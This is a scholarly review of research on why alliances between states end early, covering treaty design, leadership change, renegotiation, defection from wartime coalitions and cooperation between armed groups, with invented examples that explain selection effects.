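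Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, collected data on whether each new leader's main support came from different groups in society than the predecessor's had. In a democracy, a change in the party in power usually indicates such a shift. John Major replaced Margaret Thatcher as British prime minister in 1990, but both were Conservatives with much the same supporters. Tony Blair's victory in 1997 brought in a party with a different base. Classifying leaders in nondemocracies requires more judgement, since a dictator's support may come from a region, an ethnic group or part of the army.

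Leeds and colleagues studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. In nondemocracies, a change in the groups supporting the leader was associated with decisions to abrogate alliances before their scheduled end, but in democracies it had no effect on the probability of early termination. They conclude that alliances depend on the interests of the groups that keep leaders in power, but that democratic institutions weaken this dependence.

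This answers Tocqueville more directly than the finding that democratic alliances last longer. He was right that democracies change governments often, but those changes do not seem to lead to changes in their alliances. A new democratic leader has more people to satisfy than a dictator with a narrow base of support. The democratic leader may have to persuade a legislature and a foreign ministry before changing policy, and cannot ignore the many voters who supported the other party.

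The finding that new leaders have no effect in democracies is probably less certain than it sounds. In Leeds and Savun's overlapping sample, only 36% of alliances had any democratic members, and those alliances ended in violation less often. With so few broken treaties to study, researchers could easily miss a moderate effect. Finding a significant effect in nondemocracies but not in democracies also would not by itself show that the effects differ.

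In nondemocracies, the effects of new leaders are hard to separate from those of new regimes. Many dictatorships have no accepted procedure for handing power to a rival group, so a change in the leader's supporters may require a coup that also changes the institutions. A researcher who left out regime change could mistake its effect for that of the new supporters. The most informative cases are those where a different group takes over but keeps the same institutions.

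In 2016, Mattes and Leeds published the coding with Naoko Matsumura as a dataset called CHISOLS (Change in Source of Leader Support), which covers leaders from 1919 to 2008 in countries with more than 500,000 people. They had already used such data in a study with Royce Carroll of votes in the United Nations General Assembly, which found that countries' votes shifted more when a new leader relied on different groups for support than the predecessor had, and that the shift was larger in nondemocracies. Votes are a useful check because every member state casts them each year, whereas few alliances end in any given year. But changing a vote is much easier than ending an alliance, so a shift in votes shows that a new leader's preferences differ, not that the leader would break a treaty.

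A democratic leader can also try to bind a successor. Harrison describes a 2012 article by Mattes on how democracies since 1945 chose between a defence pact and a promise only to consult, and how such choices constrain later governments. Her sample includes only democracies, so it cannot show whether democratic leaders bind their successors more effectively than dictators do. But the study suggests that some of the stability of democratic alliances may come from treaties that leaders wrote with the next election in mind.

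## Treaty terms and the cost of breaking them

A government may keep an alliance that it would no longer sign, because if it left, it might lose trade or a naval base, and other states might trust it less. Leaders can influence these consequences when they write the treaty. Leeds and Savun therefore expected some terms to make violation rarer, and others to make renegotiation easier or harder.

They tested four terms. The last two columns give hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

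| Treaty term | Share of alliances | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-military cooperation | 47% | 0.38 (0.23 to 0.63) | 1.50 (0.77 to 2.92) |
| Ratification | 76% | 0.80 (0.43 to 1.48) | 0.40 (0.14 to 1.16) |
| Specified duration | 70% | 0.97 (0.59 to 1.61) | 2.68 (1.02 to 7.07) |
| Peacetime military coordination | 33% | 2.02 (1.49 to 2.73) | 1.20 (0.74 to 1.97) |

Military coordination has three levels (none, moderate and high), and its ratios are for one step up.

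### Linking the alliance to other business

Nearly half the treaties also cover non-military matters, such as economic cooperation, a territorial settlement or the rights of minorities, which political scientists call issue linkage. A government that breaks the military promises in such a treaty risks losing the other benefits too. Leeds and Savun estimate that linkage lowers the hazard of violation by 62%. Suppose the members of an alliance without linkage have a 3% chance of breaking it each year. Ignoring other ways the alliance could end, the chance that they break it within ten years is 26%. With linkage, it would be 11%.

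Allies who want to save the rest of the agreement may prefer to renegotiate the military part. The estimate for renegotiation is in the expected direction, but its margin of error is wide. The difference between the renegotiation and violation coefficients is clearer, at about three times its approximate standard error.

Economic cooperation may also help allies judge each other's intentions. *Signaling, Trade, and Alliance Commitment in Peacetime* (Kagotani 2011) models two allies who must each decide whether to strengthen their alliance or leave it as it is. Neither knows how much the other needs the alliance, and the alliance ends if they choose differently. Without further information, they make the same choice half the time.

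Now suppose each ally first decides whether to open its market to the other. A leader who does so loses support among producers who compete with imports, so only leaders who value the alliance highly will do it. Each side can then learn something about the other's needs from its trade policy, and the chance of agreement rises to at least 75%. In 1910, for example, Japan's parliament accepted lower tariffs on British goods to avoid trouble in the alliance with Britain, which the two governments renewed the next year.

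Kagotani also studied 388 alliances formed between 1950 and 2000, of which 161 ended or lost a member. The results were broadly consistent with the model. But the study measured actual trade between allies, not treaty provisions, and counted every kind of ending, so it is only indirect evidence that linkage clauses prevent violations.

The 62% figure may be too high because friendly states may be more willing to include trade in a military treaty, and they would probably break fewer alliances even without a trade provision.

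### Ratification and fixed terms

About three-quarters of the alliances were formal treaties that required ratification, often by a legislature. The rest were executive agreements or exchanges of diplomatic notes, which a leader could reverse as easily as make. Leeds and Savun expected ratification to discourage both violation and renegotiation. It seems to lower the hazard of renegotiation by 60%, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for violation is too imprecise to show whether ratification discourages it. If ratification makes treaties harder to amend but no harder to break, it could leave dissatisfied allies worse off.

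A treaty has a specified duration if it sets an end date or states the conditions for ending. Leaders who are unsure how long they will need an alliance may want such a clause, which gives them an occasion to revise the terms. Leeds and Savun find that specifying a duration raises the hazard of renegotiation by 168%, although the confidence interval runs from 2% to just over 600%.

A fixed term does not appear to reduce violations (the estimated ratio is almost exactly 1), even though it lets a dissatisfied government wait for the treaty to expire. One possible reason is that governments can also ignore an open-ended treaty that requires little of them, so they seldom need an expiry date to avoid an open breach. Chen (2016), in *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, gives an example of how little an unwanted treaty may require. In 1977 Bangladesh decided not to renew its treaty with India, which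 had twenty years left, and neither government abrogated or even mentioned the treaty in that time.

### Joint commands and broken treaties

Leeds and Savun expected military coordination to help an alliance last. Setting up a joint command or building shared bases is expensive, and a government that leaves would have to pay again to create something similar with a new partner. The joint force should also be more effective than two separate armies, which gives both members another reason to stay.

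They found instead that each step up in required coordination raises the hazard of violation by 102%. In their model, an alliance with high required coordination has about four times the hazard of one with none. This is one of their most precise estimates, and it agrees with an earlier study by Leeds and Sezi Anac, which found that members of alliances with high coordination broke their promises more often when war broke out.

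Leeds and Savun say they have no clear explanation, but they suggest that some ambitious treaties collapse in disputes over the coordination itself, before the joint arrangements are working. Their example is the 1980 alliance between Syria and Libya, which was supposed to integrate the two countries' armed forces completely. According to Chen, it collapsed after three months because the governments disagreed about how to design a single state.

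Leeds and Savun found no sign that the extra risk changed with an alliance's age. If such disputes were the main reason for it, the risk should be concentrated in the early years.

### How a helpful clause can look harmful

Another explanation is that governments require more coordination when they already worry that their ally will let them down. Leeds and Savun raise this possibility and say that their research design cannot separate the effect of a term from the effect of the circumstances that led leaders to choose it.

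In *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (2012), Michaela Mattes found evidence that partners of similar power adopted more burdensome safeguards in new treaties when they had a record of violating alliances. A safeguard can therefore be a sign that the alliance was risky to begin with.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose 100 pairs of allies trust each other and another 100 do not. Without a joint command, 10% of the trusting pairs and 60% of the distrustful pairs would break their alliance within ten years. A joint command halves the risk in both groups. Most trusting pairs see no need for one, so only 20 set one up, compared with 80 distrustful pairs.

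| | With a joint command | Without a joint command |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting pairs | 1 violation in 20 alliances | 8 violations in 80 alliances |
| Distrustful pairs | 24 violations in 80 alliances | 12 violations in 20 alliances |
| All pairs | 25 in 100 (25%) | 20 in 100 (20%) |

Joint commands halve the risk of violation for every pair of allies that adopts one, but a researcher without a measure of trust would conclude that they make violation more likely.

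Selection would have to be extremely strong to make such an effective safeguard appear to double the risk, as coordination does in Leeds and Savun's results. In the example, 92 of the distrustful pairs and only 8 of the trusting ones would have to adopt joint commands. If joint commands had no effect, 74 distrustful and 26 trusting pairs would be enough. Selection could therefore easily make coordination look harmful when it has no effect, but it is less likely to be hiding a large benefit.

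Leeds and Savun's check for unmeasured differences between alliances does not rule out selection, because such checks normally assume that those differences are unrelated to the predictors. Mattes finds that the pattern appears in alliances between partners of similar power, which allows a more direct test. If selection explains the result, coordination should appear more harmful in those alliances than in asymmetric ones. Researchers could also add each member's record of past violations to the model and see whether the ratio falls.

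### What the members promised

A treaty that demands more is easier to violate. A government that has promised to defend its ally may have to go to war, while one that has promised only to consult its ally just has to talk to it. Leeds and Savun's model does not include this difference. If treaties that promise active defence also tend to require more joint planning, some of the risk they attribute to coordination may come from the promise of defence.

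In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba and colleagues studied which states choose weaker alliance commitments. Of 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, 171 (32%) committed members only to consult in a crisis. In their 1912 agreement, for example, Britain and France let their military staffs plan for joint action but stated that neither government had committed itself to fight.

Chiba and colleagues argue that leaders who would face serious consequences for breaking a promise are more careful about what they promise. Democratic leaders are their main example. The predicted chance that an alliance requires only consultation is 20% if none of the founding members is a democracy, 35% if half are, and 55% if all are. The estimates control for the threat the members faced, how similar their foreign policies were, how many members there were, and whether the alliance began in wartime.

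Democracies also limit their defence pacts more often, for example to attacks by a named country or in a certain region. Of the 260 defence pacts in the data, 116 contained such a limit. The difference between pacts with no democracies and those made up entirely of democracies was statistically significant, but the difference between half-democratic and fully democratic pacts was not, partly because democracies sign few defence pacts only with each other.

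Careful governments choose promises that are easy to keep, so narrow promises may look more effective than they are. This selection effect runs in the opposite direction from the one in Mattes's case. To find out whether a clause changes behaviour, researchers have to compare governments that were about equally likely to keep their word without it.

### Renegotiating instead of leaving

Most research on how alliances end has focused on violation, but a dissatisfied member can also ask for different terms. Chen studied 125 bilateral treaties between 1945 and 2001 and found 55 revisions and 47 abrogations. The study leaves out treaties that ended on schedule or because a member lost its independence. It counts supplementary agreements, such as the US-Japan defence guidelines, as revisions, so its definition of renegotiation is somewhat broader than Leeds and Savun's.

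For each year, Chen's model estimates the chance that the allies kept the treaty unchanged, revised it or abrogated it. The table shows how four conditions changed the predicted chance of a revision in a given year.

| Condition | Chance without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| A member publicly asks to renegotiate | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| The allies have agreed to build military installations | 2.3% | 9.9% |
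| A member forms an alliance with a third state | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| The treaty sets up a formal organisation | 2.8% | 4.1% (not significant) |

Chen attributes the effect of installations to their being costly to build and tied to the alliance, which gives both sides a reason to find new terms rather than lose the installations. But allies with installations also seem more likely to abrogate. That estimate falls just short of statistical significance in the main model but is significant in a version that adjusts for how likely the allies were to seek renegotiation. The data therefore do not show that installations lead allies to choose revision over abrogation.

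This result is similar to Leeds and Savun's for military coordination, but it doesn't independently confirm theirs because Chen started from their dataset. Both results fit the idea that close military cooperation gives allies more to disagree about.

The effect of a public request is hard to interpret. A request may pressure an ally to respond, but a government may also wait to go public until it expects a deal. Many negotiations stay secret, and Chen could not find an earlier request for 22 of the revised treaties. Public requests were also followed by more abrogations, though the increase was small, from 0.6% to 1.0% a year.

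Treaties with a dispute-resolution procedure were much less likely than others to be revised, and about as likely to be abrogated. Chen expected fewer revisions because allies can use the procedure to settle a disagreement without reopening the treaty. The result could also mean that such treaties are harder to change, in which case fewer revisions would not indicate a healthier alliance.

The alliance between Britain and Japan shows how far renegotiation can extend a partnership. The two governments signed their first treaty in 1902 because both feared Russia's expansion in East Asia. By 1905 Japan was winning its war with Russia, and that danger had largely passed. Britain and Japan still wrote a new treaty that year, two years before the first was due to expire, and replaced it in 1911, four years early. Both wanted to protect their overseas territories, and Japan also wanted Britain to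 accept its gains in Korea.

The alliance had no formal institutions, and its members negotiated both revisions in secret, so the revisions required neither an organisation nor a public request. An expiry date did not force the members to make them either. The alliance lasted almost two decades, until the United States pressed Britain to give it up.

### Fighting between allies

A treaty can also affect whether its members fight each other. In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007) measured how long pairs of allied states went without a military dispute in which both sides used force, using data from 1816 to 2001. Such a dispute occurred in 135 of 3,695 periods of alliance, or about 4%.

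Long and colleagues measure military coordination by counting how many of three things a treaty requires: peacetime cooperation between the armed forces, an integrated command, and a joint military organisation. Each requirement lowers the hazard of fighting by 31%, and all three together lower it by 67%. They argue that armies that work together learn about each other's strength, so either government is less likely to misjudge the other and start a fight.

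Military coordination therefore seems to make allies less likely to fight each other but more likely to break their treaty. The lower rate of fighting makes it less plausible that hostile states were the ones that adopted joint commands, which is one version of the selection argument, because hostile states should have fought more often. Selection could still explain the violations if the states that adopt joint commands doubt that their ally would help in a war but do not expect to fight that ally.

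Part of the apparent benefit may come from how Long and colleagues define the outcome. They observe a pair only while it is allied. If two governments quarrel, end the alliance and start fighting the following year, they count the alliance as having ended peacefully. Allies with joint commands may break their treaties earlier in a quarrel, so more of their fighting happens after the pair has left the data. Following each pair for a few years after the alliance ended would show how often former allies fight in that period.

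Their arbitration results look even more like a selection effect. Alliances that created a permanent commission to resolve disputes had a hazard of fighting 269% higher than alliances without one. Long and colleagues suggest that governments may set up such commissions when the tension between them is already severe. The increase was still 216% in a model that adjusts for which states form alliances, but that model does not adjust for which allies decide they need a commission.

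### Whether age protects an alliance

The studies disagree on whether older alliances are more or less likely to end than new ones. Members of an older alliance have learned to work together, which might help it last, but the circumstances in which they signed the treaty have also had longer to change.

Bennett found that an alliance's risk of ending rises with age, while Gartzke and Weisiger found that it falls at first and rises later. The difference may come from Bennett's Weibull model, which cannot represent a change of direction. It could show a steady rise even if the risk really falls for some years and then rises for longer.

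Kagotani used a log-logistic model, in which the hazard either falls throughout or rises and then falls. This model can fit alliances that fail before they mature, but not the pattern that Gartzke and Weisiger found. Leeds and Savun's Cox model could fit any of these patterns, but they did not report the shape of the baseline hazard.

Expiry dates are a more likely explanation for Bennett's result than hidden differences between alliances, which cannot explain it because they make the risk appear to fall with age. Suppose that 100 alliances all have ten-year terms, and that members break them at a constant rate of 3% a year. The risk of an alliance ending is 3% a year for nine years and then jumps in the tenth, when all the remaining treaties expire. A researcher who counted every ending would find that the risk rises with age, even though the rate at which members broke their treaties stayed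 the same.

Revisions create the opposite problem, because a new treaty can reset an alliance's recorded age to zero. Britain and Japan were allies for almost two decades, but a dataset of treaties can record their alliance as three short ones. To find out whether age protects an alliance, researchers would have to distinguish the age of the treaty from the age of the relationship, and estimate the risks of violation and expiry separately.

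The risk of fighting between allies seems to fall as their alliance ages. In one of Long and colleagues' models, the hazard is about 19% lower in the sixteenth year of an alliance than in the fourth. But this may be only because the pairs most prone to fight did so early.

### The price of leaving

States with a record of violating alliances are less likely to be able to form new ones, according to Chiba and colleagues' summary of two articles. The articles are *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), by Douglas Gibler, and *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), by Mark Crescenzi and colleagues.

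A lack of new alliances could also mean that the state no longer wants any. A government that left one alliance to regain its independence may not look for another. Mattes's finding helps here because it concerns states that did sign new treaties. If partners with a poor record have to accept more burdensome safeguards, their past conduct hurts them even when they find an ally. A study that only counts their new alliances would then understate the harm.

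Leaving an alliance can be unpopular at home too, even when the treaty permits it. In *The art of uncommitment*, Levin and Kobayashi (2022) ran two survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They asked about a president who ends an alliance in peacetime by following the legal procedure, without breaking a promise. The president still lost public support. The loss was larger and lasted longer if respondents saw the ally as loyal and similar to the United States, or if experts widely opposed the withdrawal.

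Leaders seem to anticipate a public backlash when they abandon an ally. In January 1950 President Truman announced that American soldiers would not defend Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan against the Chinese communists. Levin and Kobayashi write that fear of this backlash had apparently delayed and slowed the administration's withdrawal of support. If leaders avoid unpopular withdrawals, the ones they make will tend to do them the least political damage, so researchers cannot measure the usual damage just by looking at past cases. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide which respondents read about a withdrawal.

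However, a drop in support in a survey may not lose a president an election, and leaders can try to change voters' minds. Bäcker-Peral and Park (2023), in *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization*, used four survey experiments to study American support for defending South Korea. They conclude that leaders may be able to influence voters and so reduce the domestic political damage from abandoning an ally. That damage would then depend partly on whether the president's party and its supporters accept the reasons for leaving.

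Most of the alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample had no democratic members, so we can learn little about them from these experiments. Their leaders may have had to worry about generals or a ruling party, but a survey of American voters cannot show how such groups would react to a broken treaty.

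## Coalitions at war and alliances between armed groups

Only about a third of the states that have fought on the same side in a war were formally allied when it began. Syria, for example, sent troops to the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1991, though it had no defence treaty with the United States. Alliance datasets leave out partnerships like this one and can also show an alliance as intact after one of its members has stopped fighting.

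A coalition is a set of actors fighting the same opponent, with or without a treaty. Studies of coalitions examine whether a state keeps fighting once it has joined a war, whereas the studies of wartime reliability discussed earlier examine whether it joins its ally's war at all. A state abandons its partners if it stops fighting while they still want the war to continue.

### Who leaves a war early

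Alex Weisiger's *Exiting the Coalition* (2016) studies abandonment among 208 coalition members in wars between states from 1816 to 2003. Of these, 41 (20%) left early, 32 of them voluntarily. The other nine left involuntarily, as can happen when an enemy overruns a country.

Weisiger expected a government's decision to depend on where its troops were fighting and how the war was going. He therefore distinguished states that shared a front with a partner from states that fought separately. Suppose Norland, Sudland and Merova are all at war with Ostria. Norland and Sudland share a front because they hold a single line in the west, while Merova fights separately in the mountains to the south.

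His measure of battle losses records whether they have worsened. In the first six months of the invented war, the coalition and Ostria each lose 10,000 soldiers, so the coalition suffers half of the deaths. In the seventh month it loses 6,000 and Ostria loses 2,000, so its losses have worsened, because it suffers 75% of that month's deaths. A coalition that suffered 75% of the deaths throughout the war would have fared worse overall, but its losses would not have worsened. The measure can also be applied to a single member. If Merova's front stayed quiet in the seventh month, the coalition's losses worsened but Merova's did not.

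Weisiger's full model predicts that after a year of war, 30% of states fighting separately have left, compared with 4% of states on a common front. If the ratio between the two hazards is constant over time, these figures imply that fighting separately multiplies the hazard of leaving by about nine.

One likely reason is that leaving a common front is dangerous. If Norland withdraws, Ostria can attack through the gap and may catch Norland's army on its way home. Merova, by contrast, can end the fighting on its own border by signing an armistice. Ostria also has more to gain from a deal with Merova, because Ostria can then send its southern army west.

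Some of the difference may come from the kinds of states that share a front. A small country that sends one brigade to serve inside a larger ally's army risks little by staying, and may depend on that ally for supplies and transport. Neighbours invaded by the same enemy have similar reasons to fight on. To separate these influences from the effect of sharing a front, researchers could look at states whose front changed during a war, for instance because a partner's army arrived to reinforce them.

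### When the coalition is losing

Weisiger found that states were more likely to leave when the coalition's losses worsened, but not when their own did. This makes more sense if governments leave because they doubt the coalition can still win than if they leave mainly because they can no longer bear their own casualties. A state with few casualties has good reason to leave if its partners are collapsing, because it will soon face the enemy alone.

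The evidence that a state's own losses don't matter is weaker. Each member's losses are part of the coalition's, so the two measures overlap, and a model with at most 41 departures cannot separate their effects very precisely. The analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of a state's own losses.

The finding that partners leave coalitions when the enemy is winning seems to conflict with Walt's expectation that danger holds allies together, because a winning enemy is more dangerous than before. But Walt also described states that changed sides because they expected to lose. Allies want protection, and an alliance provides less of it once the enemy is strong enough to beat all of them together. Danger may therefore hold a coalition together until members stop believing that fighting on will help. Leeds and Savun's model could not show such a turning point because it tracks only declines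 in threat.

*Speaking with one voice* (Min 2022) examines two centuries of wars and finds that a coalition's willingness to negotiate depended on its successes and failures in battle and on how evenly its members shared the fighting. Min compares coalition members to hunters who need each other to catch a stag but could each go after a rabbit alone. The hunters are likely to continue if they have the stag surrounded, but may consider going after rabbits instead if the stag keeps injuring them.

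Most wartime coalitions do not divide contributions very evenly among their members. Min's index of inequality equals 1 if one member contributes everything and 0.5 if two members contribute the same amount, and the median across wartime coalitions is 0.66. A count of departures gives every member equal weight, but the loss of a dominant member will usually end the coalition's war, while the loss of a minor one may hardly affect it.

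### One departure after another

A state is much more likely to leave a coalition if another partner has recently left. Weisiger's coefficient is 2.28, which gives a hazard ratio of 9.8. A partner's recent exit would therefore raise a 1% monthly chance of leaving to nearly 10%.

The end of the First World War shows how one member's exit from a coalition can lead to the next. Bulgaria signed an armistice on 29 September 1918, the Ottoman Empire on 30 October, Austria-Hungary on 3 November and Germany on 11 November. Bulgaria's exit directly weakened the position of the members still fighting, because it opened the way for Allied troops to advance towards Constantinople and the Danube. A departure can also make the remaining members afraid of negotiating last, when the enemy no longer needs to offer them anything.

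However, members of a failing coalition might leave in quick succession even if none of them influenced the others. By the autumn of 1918 all four governments had watched Germany's last offensive fail, and each could have concluded separately that the war was lost. Weisiger's model partly accounts for this by including battle losses, but governments also know about food shortages, mutinies and new enemy divisions, which are not part of casualty figures. The ratio of 9.8 probably reflects both contagion and bad news that reached every member.

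The estimate must also come from coalitions with at least three members, because once one member leaves a coalition of two, the other has no partner left to abandon. Many of the relevant cases are therefore likely to come from a few large wars. If most of the clusters do too, the evidence is weaker than the number of departures suggests.

### New leaders during a war

In Weisiger's model, a new leader multiplies the hazard of leaving by about 2.7. The old leader may have staked a career on the war, while a successor can blame it on the previous government. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946-2001*, noted that earlier research had largely ignored leadership changes during military operations.

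Italy left the Second World War after both a change of leader and worsening losses. The Allies landed in Sicily in July 1943, the king dismissed Mussolini two weeks later, and the new government signed an armistice in September. Since military failure helped to bring Mussolini down, it is hard to say how much the change of leader mattered by itself. The same problem affects the statistics, because leaders who are losing a war are more likely to lose office. Weisiger's model compares states with similar battle losses, but such states can have very different prospects in the war. Cases in which a leader died of natural causes would provide a cleaner test, although there may be too few of them.

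Spain's withdrawal from Iraq had less to do with the battlefield. In April 2004 Prime Minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero announced that Spain's troops would leave immediately. His party had just defeated the government that sent them. Mello's *Paths towards Coalition Defection* treats the withdrawal as a case of a democracy deserting its coalition. The coalition was by then fighting an insurgency, so the case is outside Weisiger's data on wars between states.

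Spain stayed in NATO when Zapatero withdrew its troops from the coalition in Iraq, so an alliance dataset would show no change. Zapatero had different supporters from his predecessor, but Leeds and colleagues found that such a shift between democratic leaders did not make alliances more likely to end early. A democratic leader may find it much easier to bring soldiers home from a coalition than to renounce a treaty.

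### Offers of a separate peace

An enemy can try to split a coalition by offering one member a better deal than it could expect by fighting on, which political scientists call a wedge strategy. Suppose Merova belongs to a coalition fighting Ostria and wants a province that it values at 50. It thinks it has a 60% chance of winning the province if it keeps fighting, but expects further losses equivalent to 20. Fighting on is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 20 = 10 to Merova, so Ostria would have to offer more than that. If the coalition suffers heavy losses and Merova lowers its estimate of its chances to 45%, fighting on is worth only 2.5, and a much smaller concession would be enough.

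The same losses leave Ostria less eager to make a wedge offer, because it now expects to win anyway. Such an offer is most attractive to an enemy that is in trouble, or that could use the freed troops to defeat the other coalition members.

Merova also has to trust the offer, because nothing prevents Ostria from taking the province back once it has beaten Norland and Sudland. This may help explain why some generous offers fail. In 1879, when Chile was at war with Peru and Bolivia, it tried to win Bolivia over by offering to help it acquire Peruvian territory around Tacna and Arica. Bolivia refused and kept fighting until the two partners lost the battle of Tacna in 1880. It then left the war without any reward, and Peru had to fight on largely alone.

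Coalition partners often try to rule out such deals by promising not to make a separate peace. Britain, France and Russia did so in September 1914, but Russia's Bolshevik government signed its own peace with Germany in March 1918. Germany and Italy promised in 1939 that in a joint war they would conclude an armistice or peace only in full agreement, and Italy broke that promise in 1943. German forces already in Italy then disarmed Italian units and occupied much of the country. Leaving the alliance harmed Italy far more because its partner's army was there than because it had made a written promise.

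These failures do not prove that the clauses are useless. Britain and France kept their 1914 promise to each other. Governments may also demand such clauses mainly from partners they distrust, as seems to happen with joint commands, which would make the clauses look less effective than they are.

### Coalitions that are winning

Winning coalitions have almost never broken up before the war ended, even though members close to victory no longer need each other as much and may disagree about the spoils. Weisiger finds only one clear case, in 1866, when Prussia left the war it was fighting alongside Italy.

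Prussia and Italy had signed an alliance against Austria that April. In May, Austria tried to split the allies by offering to give up Venetia, the province Italy wanted, if Italy stayed neutral. Italy refused and went to war in June. It lost to the Austrians at Custoza within days, but Prussia defeated Austria decisively at Königgrätz on 3 July. Bismarck wanted to end the war before France could intervene, and Prussia signed a preliminary peace on 26 July. Italy still hoped to conquer more territory, but it could not face Austria's whole army alone and agreed to an armistice in August.

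Prussia had fought in Bohemia and Italy in the south, so the case fits Weisiger's finding about separate fronts. Their treaty barred either country from making peace without the other's consent, but neither could withhold consent once Austria had agreed to cede Venetia to Italy and equivalent territory to Prussia. Austria had by then ceded Venetia to France, which was to pass it on to Italy. Prussia could therefore argue that Italy already had what the treaty promised.

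Members left a winning coalition in only one case in nearly two centuries, which suggests that partners usually don't quarrel over spoils until the enemy has surrendered, as happened in the Balkan League. A partner that leaves a winning war early gives up influence over the settlement. The war is also often only a few weeks from ending, which makes it easier for a partner to stay and leaves the coalition less time to break up. If researchers identify winning coalitions by the final outcome, they also exclude coalitions that were winning until a member's departure made them lose.

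### Cooperation between armed groups

Rebels and terrorist organisations also form partnerships against a common enemy, usually a government. According to Popovic's *Inter-Rebel Alliances in the Shadow of Foreign Sponsors*, a 2012 study by Seden Akcinaroglu found cooperation among the government's opponents in fewer than half of the civil conflicts since the Second World War.

No court can force a state to defend its ally, but states have written treaties, and most expect to exist for a long time. Bacon (2017), in *Hurdles to International Terrorist Alliances*, argues that terrorist groups lack much of what makes an alliance promise believable. Two groups in different countries may not expect to deal with each other long enough to make cheating unprofitable. They often know little about each other's past conduct, and there is nobody to punish a betrayal. An ally can also draw its own enemies'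 attention to a group, alienate the group's supporters or leak its secrets. Bacon found that even al Qaeda, which was unusually successful at recruiting allies, faced these problems.

The main source on how alliances between armed groups end is the Militant Group Alliances and Relationships dataset (MGAR), which covers 2,613 groups from 1950 to 2016. As *Honor Among Thieves* (Blair, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2020) explains, MGAR codes each pair of groups in each year. It records a material alliance if one group gave the other money, weapons, training, help with operations or the use of territory, and a rhetorical alliance if there were only statements of support. Neither requires an agreement, so "alliance" covers far more here than it does for states.

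An alliance in these data ends when two groups that cooperated in one year do not cooperate in the next. Unlike ATOP, MGAR can therefore record a partnership that fades without any announcement. But if the data still list the pair in the following year, MGAR records a quarrel, a merger and a police raid that destroys one of the groups as the same kind of ending.

Armed groups rarely cooperated, doing so in about 5,700 of the 7.4 million pair-years in the data (a pair-year is one pair of groups in one year). Of those 5,700, 87% were years of material support. The mean and spread that Blair and colleagues report for new alliances imply that between 570 and 1,640 began, so the average alliance lasted between about three and a half and ten years. The range is wide because the published figures are rounded, but it suggests that armed groups' alliances last no longer than those of states, and perhaps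 end much sooner. Many pairs broke up and allied again, so a single relationship can appear as several short alliances.

Dates are uncertain too. If coders found evidence of cooperation in 2003 and 2005 but not in 2004, they had to judge whether it had continued. MGAR also lists many aliases and front organisations as separate groups, according to Kahn (2025), who used it in *No Time to Die* to study how long terrorist groups survive. If a group changes its name and enters the data as a new one, a continuing partnership looks like one alliance ending and another beginning. After cleaning the list, Kahn was left with 652 groups that also appeared in a separate list of terrorist organisations.

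### Shared ideology and repression

Blair and colleagues argue that a common ideology helps armed groups keep cooperating when governments are repressive. They counted two groups as sharing an ideology if they had the same religion or had leftist, right-wing, nationalist or environmentalist aims in common. They measured repression with an index of human rights abuses, using the score of the more repressive of the two groups' home countries.

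They found almost no effect of shared ideology when they estimated a single effect across all conditions. The hazard ratio for the end of a material alliance is 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.36). They then allowed the effect to vary with repression. The table shows the hazard ratios for shared ideology that their coefficients imply at average repression and at one standard deviation below and above it.

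| Repression | Cox model | Competing-risks model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.74 | 0.25 |

In both models, ideology appears to matter more as repression increases, but by different amounts. In the Cox model, shared ideology lowers the hazard by 26% under high repression, and the change in its effect is significant only at the 10% level. In the competing-risks model, the reduction is 75%, and the change is significant at the 5% level. The competing-risks model uses Fine and Gray's method, which Paul Allison considers unsuitable for finding causes, and unlike the Cox model, it does not allow for the same pair breaking up more than once. The Cox model, however, treats a shift from material to rhetorical support as censoring.

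Repression is a form of outside danger, so the finding is relevant to Walt's argument. In the Cox model, the hazard falls slightly with repression for groups that share an ideology and rises slightly for groups that do not. Neither trend is precise enough to be convincing alone. If the pattern is real, a common enemy is not enough to hold two groups together. Police pressure gives each group reasons to inform on the other or to accept an amnesty, so they may need another basis for trust.

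Missing information probably does not explain the result. Coders more often lacked details of cooperation between ideologically similar groups in repressive countries, and the main analysis counts such gaps as no alliance. Some alliances that had gone underground may therefore appear to have ended, but this would make shared ideology seem less helpful under repression than it is. The results also held when Blair and colleagues dropped cases with conflicting records of this kind.

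A bigger weakness is the broad measure of ideology, under which 58% of all pairs of groups share one. Two separatist movements on different continents count as similar because both are nationalist, even if they have nothing else in common. Studying one ideology at a time helps only a little. The effect of shared religion on material alliances changes with repression at almost the same rate as the effect of shared ideology in general, but with a much wider margin of error. For shared leftism, the change is smaller and significant only at the 10% level.

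Blair and colleagues also conclude that ideology helps to sustain material alliances but not rhetorical ones. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the model of rhetorical alliances has only 551 pair-years, compared with 3,490 for material ones, and its margin of error is very large. In their analysis of religion, the estimate is larger for rhetorical alliances than for material ones, the opposite of their conclusion about ideology as a whole.

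A shared base of support may not affect alliances in the same way as a shared ideology. Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022), in *Rebel Constituencies and Civil War Alliances*, argue that appealing to people of the same ideology or ethnicity draws rebel groups together, but that this pull is offset among groups of the same ethnicity, which may compete for the same recruits and for the right to represent the same people. Their study examines which groups become allies, so it leaves open whether alliances within an ethnic group are more likely to break.

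### Strength, age and survival

Unequal strength does not seem to protect alliances between armed groups, although Leeds and Savun found that it protected alliances between states. For armed groups' material alliances, moving from equal strength to complete dominance by one side changes the hazard of termination by an estimated 3%, with a confidence interval from a 19% reduction to a 30% increase. However, Blair and colleagues measured a group's strength by the number of attacks it carried out, which is a crude guide to what it could offer an ally.

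Alliances between older armed groups last longer. If both groups in a pair are ten years older than the groups in another pair, their material alliance has a 28% lower hazard of ending. Older groups may be better at managing partners, but they are also the ones that have avoided destruction, and an alliance ends when one of its two members is destroyed.

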